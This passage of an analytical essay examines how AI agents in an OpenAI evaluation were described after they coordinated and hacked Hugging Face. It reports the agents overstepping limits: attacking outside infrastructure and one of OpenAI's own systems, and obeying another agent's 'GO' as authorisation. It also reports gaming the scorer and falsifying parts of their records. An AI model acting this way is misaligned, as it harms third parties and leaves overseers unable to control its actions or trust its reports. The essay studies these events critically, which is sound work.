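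That is a machine explanation, with a cause that engineers can change. OpenAI hasn't reported running the obvious test, which is to train two copies of a model, one with practice in delegating and one without, and put both in the same situation.

Some agents also refused to take part. One of their logs contains the words "clearly unethical. We won't." The logs OpenAI has published for several agents contradict the Mint column's claim that the agents didn't even pause before doing something that would have made a person with a conscience balk. *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, makes a better argument, that software will try every option to reach its goal if nobody has specified its limits. Yet many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. The limit was clear enough for them to describe, but nothing enforced it, which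 was also the weakness of Lemkin's code freeze on Replit.

OpenAI's "outlier scenario" is the weakest of the descriptions. Its models had never solved 22% of the tasks in the test, so tasks that looked impossible were not rare. The first messages in May came from agents working on quite different problems, including one agent that couldn't reach a protein file it needed. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found another of the agents' message boards, with about 18,000 messages, on an obscure German wiki, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents. Engineers should design systems to withstand conditions that occur this often.

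### One episode in two vocabularies

During the break-in, an agent had code ready to run on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its log that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word GO on the board, with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent described this in its log as "GO authorization" and went ahead.

In mental language, the story might go like this. An agent wanted to attack Hugging Face but hesitated because it knew this was wrong. A bolder agent ordered it to act within six minutes. Relieved to have permission, the first agent forgot its scruples.

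In a mechanical description, a model generated text that classified an action as outside its task, and it issued no command. The program around it then added a message from the board to its input. The model's next output classified that message as authorisation and issued the command, although nobody with authority over the test had taken part.

The logs don't support the word "relieved". It appears in the first, mental version because people in that position usually are relieved, which is what Dijkstra meant about losing control of the associations. The mechanical version makes the missing approval easier to see, and suggests that commands of this kind should need permission from something other than the model. The mental version suggests teaching agents whose orders count. OpenAI is building training exercises for this, in which models learn to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also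 used mental language in its own account of the episode, writing that the agent "forgot its initial qualms".

*El peligro de la IA empieza en el lenguaje*, a column in the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador, carries out the same exercise on the agents' search for a way round the scorer. In its intentional version, the agents were afraid of being caught and attacked a third party to protect their secret. In its computational version, an optimisation process with an incorrect model of its evaluator used resources to secure something it had already secured. The column prefers the second version, which removes the fear and the guilt but keeps "an incorrect model of its evaluator", a longer term for a false belief. Without that false belief, nobody could explain why the agents kept going for days after they had the flags.

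Correcting the agents' belief would have been an odd repair. If OpenAI had told them that the scorer checked only the flag, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would have passed the test by cheating.

The two main reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An engineer who believed OpenAI might start by storing the answers more securely, while one who believed Wijk and colleagues would worry more about what models do when they don't know how they will be scored. Both conclusions rest largely on the agents' own text. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI systems, which Wijk told the press were very credulous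 about the agents' reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

### Whether the wording reached decisions

OpenAI published its repairs on August 26, three days before Patel's essay, so the talk of civilizations can't have influenced them. The plan covers nearly every row of the table. It includes stronger isolation for tests, monitoring of the most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests, training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is broken, and clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's account is full of "misaligned" agents, a "swarm" and a "collective", but the company still found faults in its own procedures. It may have had other reasons to look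 for them, such as the prospect of facing regulators.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list the inquiries that soon followed from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They complain that much of the public language around these inquiries slips into talk of rogue agents, and predict that this could thwart the inquiries. But the Alabama and Montana announcements they link to are about investigating OpenAI over a data breach, the same term officials would use if a company had lost its customers' files.

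California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena as part of the state's inquiry. If the break-in led to a court case, one question would probably be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The company could answer that the attack astonished even specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That argument is stronger for early May than for July 7, when OpenAI restarted the tests after agents had already taken over one of its own systems. Criminal law may be harder to apply. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the offence is to hack a website knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A court would consider what OpenAI's employees knew, regardless of what people think about the agents' knowledge.

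Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies call AI autonomous when a harm is spectacular and just a tool when it is mundane, and that both descriptions shift responsibility away from the companies. OpenAI's statements fit this pattern only in part. Its technical report describes the incident as the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which matches Molnar's account of spectacular harms. But Altman called the technology a tool in the argument over the same incident.

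Wording had a clearer effect on other writers. Roberts reports that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose linked to Patel's essay on September 3 and described agents that "set aside their qualms" and others that were "conscientious objectors". Roose may not have taken the word "qualms" from Patel, since OpenAI had used it a week earlier. Roberts also reports coming away from the essay believing that the agents were something like sentient, until Seth's arguments changed that. Such first-hand accounts from readers are rare, but this is one person's experience, and the larger experiments on anthropomorphic wording found almost no such effect.

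The dispute also produced advice for journalists. In September the Associated Press warned them that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and told them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli endorses this advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She gives the example of a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi unaided, having learned on an earlier vacation that the password required only a last name and room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, only that the child was good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. The example works as a joke about the headlines, but it describes the agents by comparing them to a child.

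Nobody has shown that the more serious predictions came true, namely that the word "rogue" would lead an investigator to overlook OpenAI's management, that Patel's essay would win support for AI rights, or that it would help someone restrict open-source AI, as the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted. The first is the most plausible, because Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user less when the AI had chosen to hack. Like some of the mock jurors, a juror who blamed the agents might also not pass that blame on to the company.

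OpenAI probably influenced accounts of the break-in more by choosing what outsiders could examine than by its wording. It set the scope of the independent investigation, which covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between June 26 and July 13. The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how the company handled the incident. The independent researchers produced 91 pages about the agents, but OpenAI remains the main source on what its staff decided. Writers can therefore find hundreds of examples of the agents' dialogue and motives, but almost none for the people on call on June 27.

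Readers drew different lessons from the same investigation. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one person asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join in, so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". Another wanted OpenAI to give outside investigators the access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested a law to compel companies that refuse.
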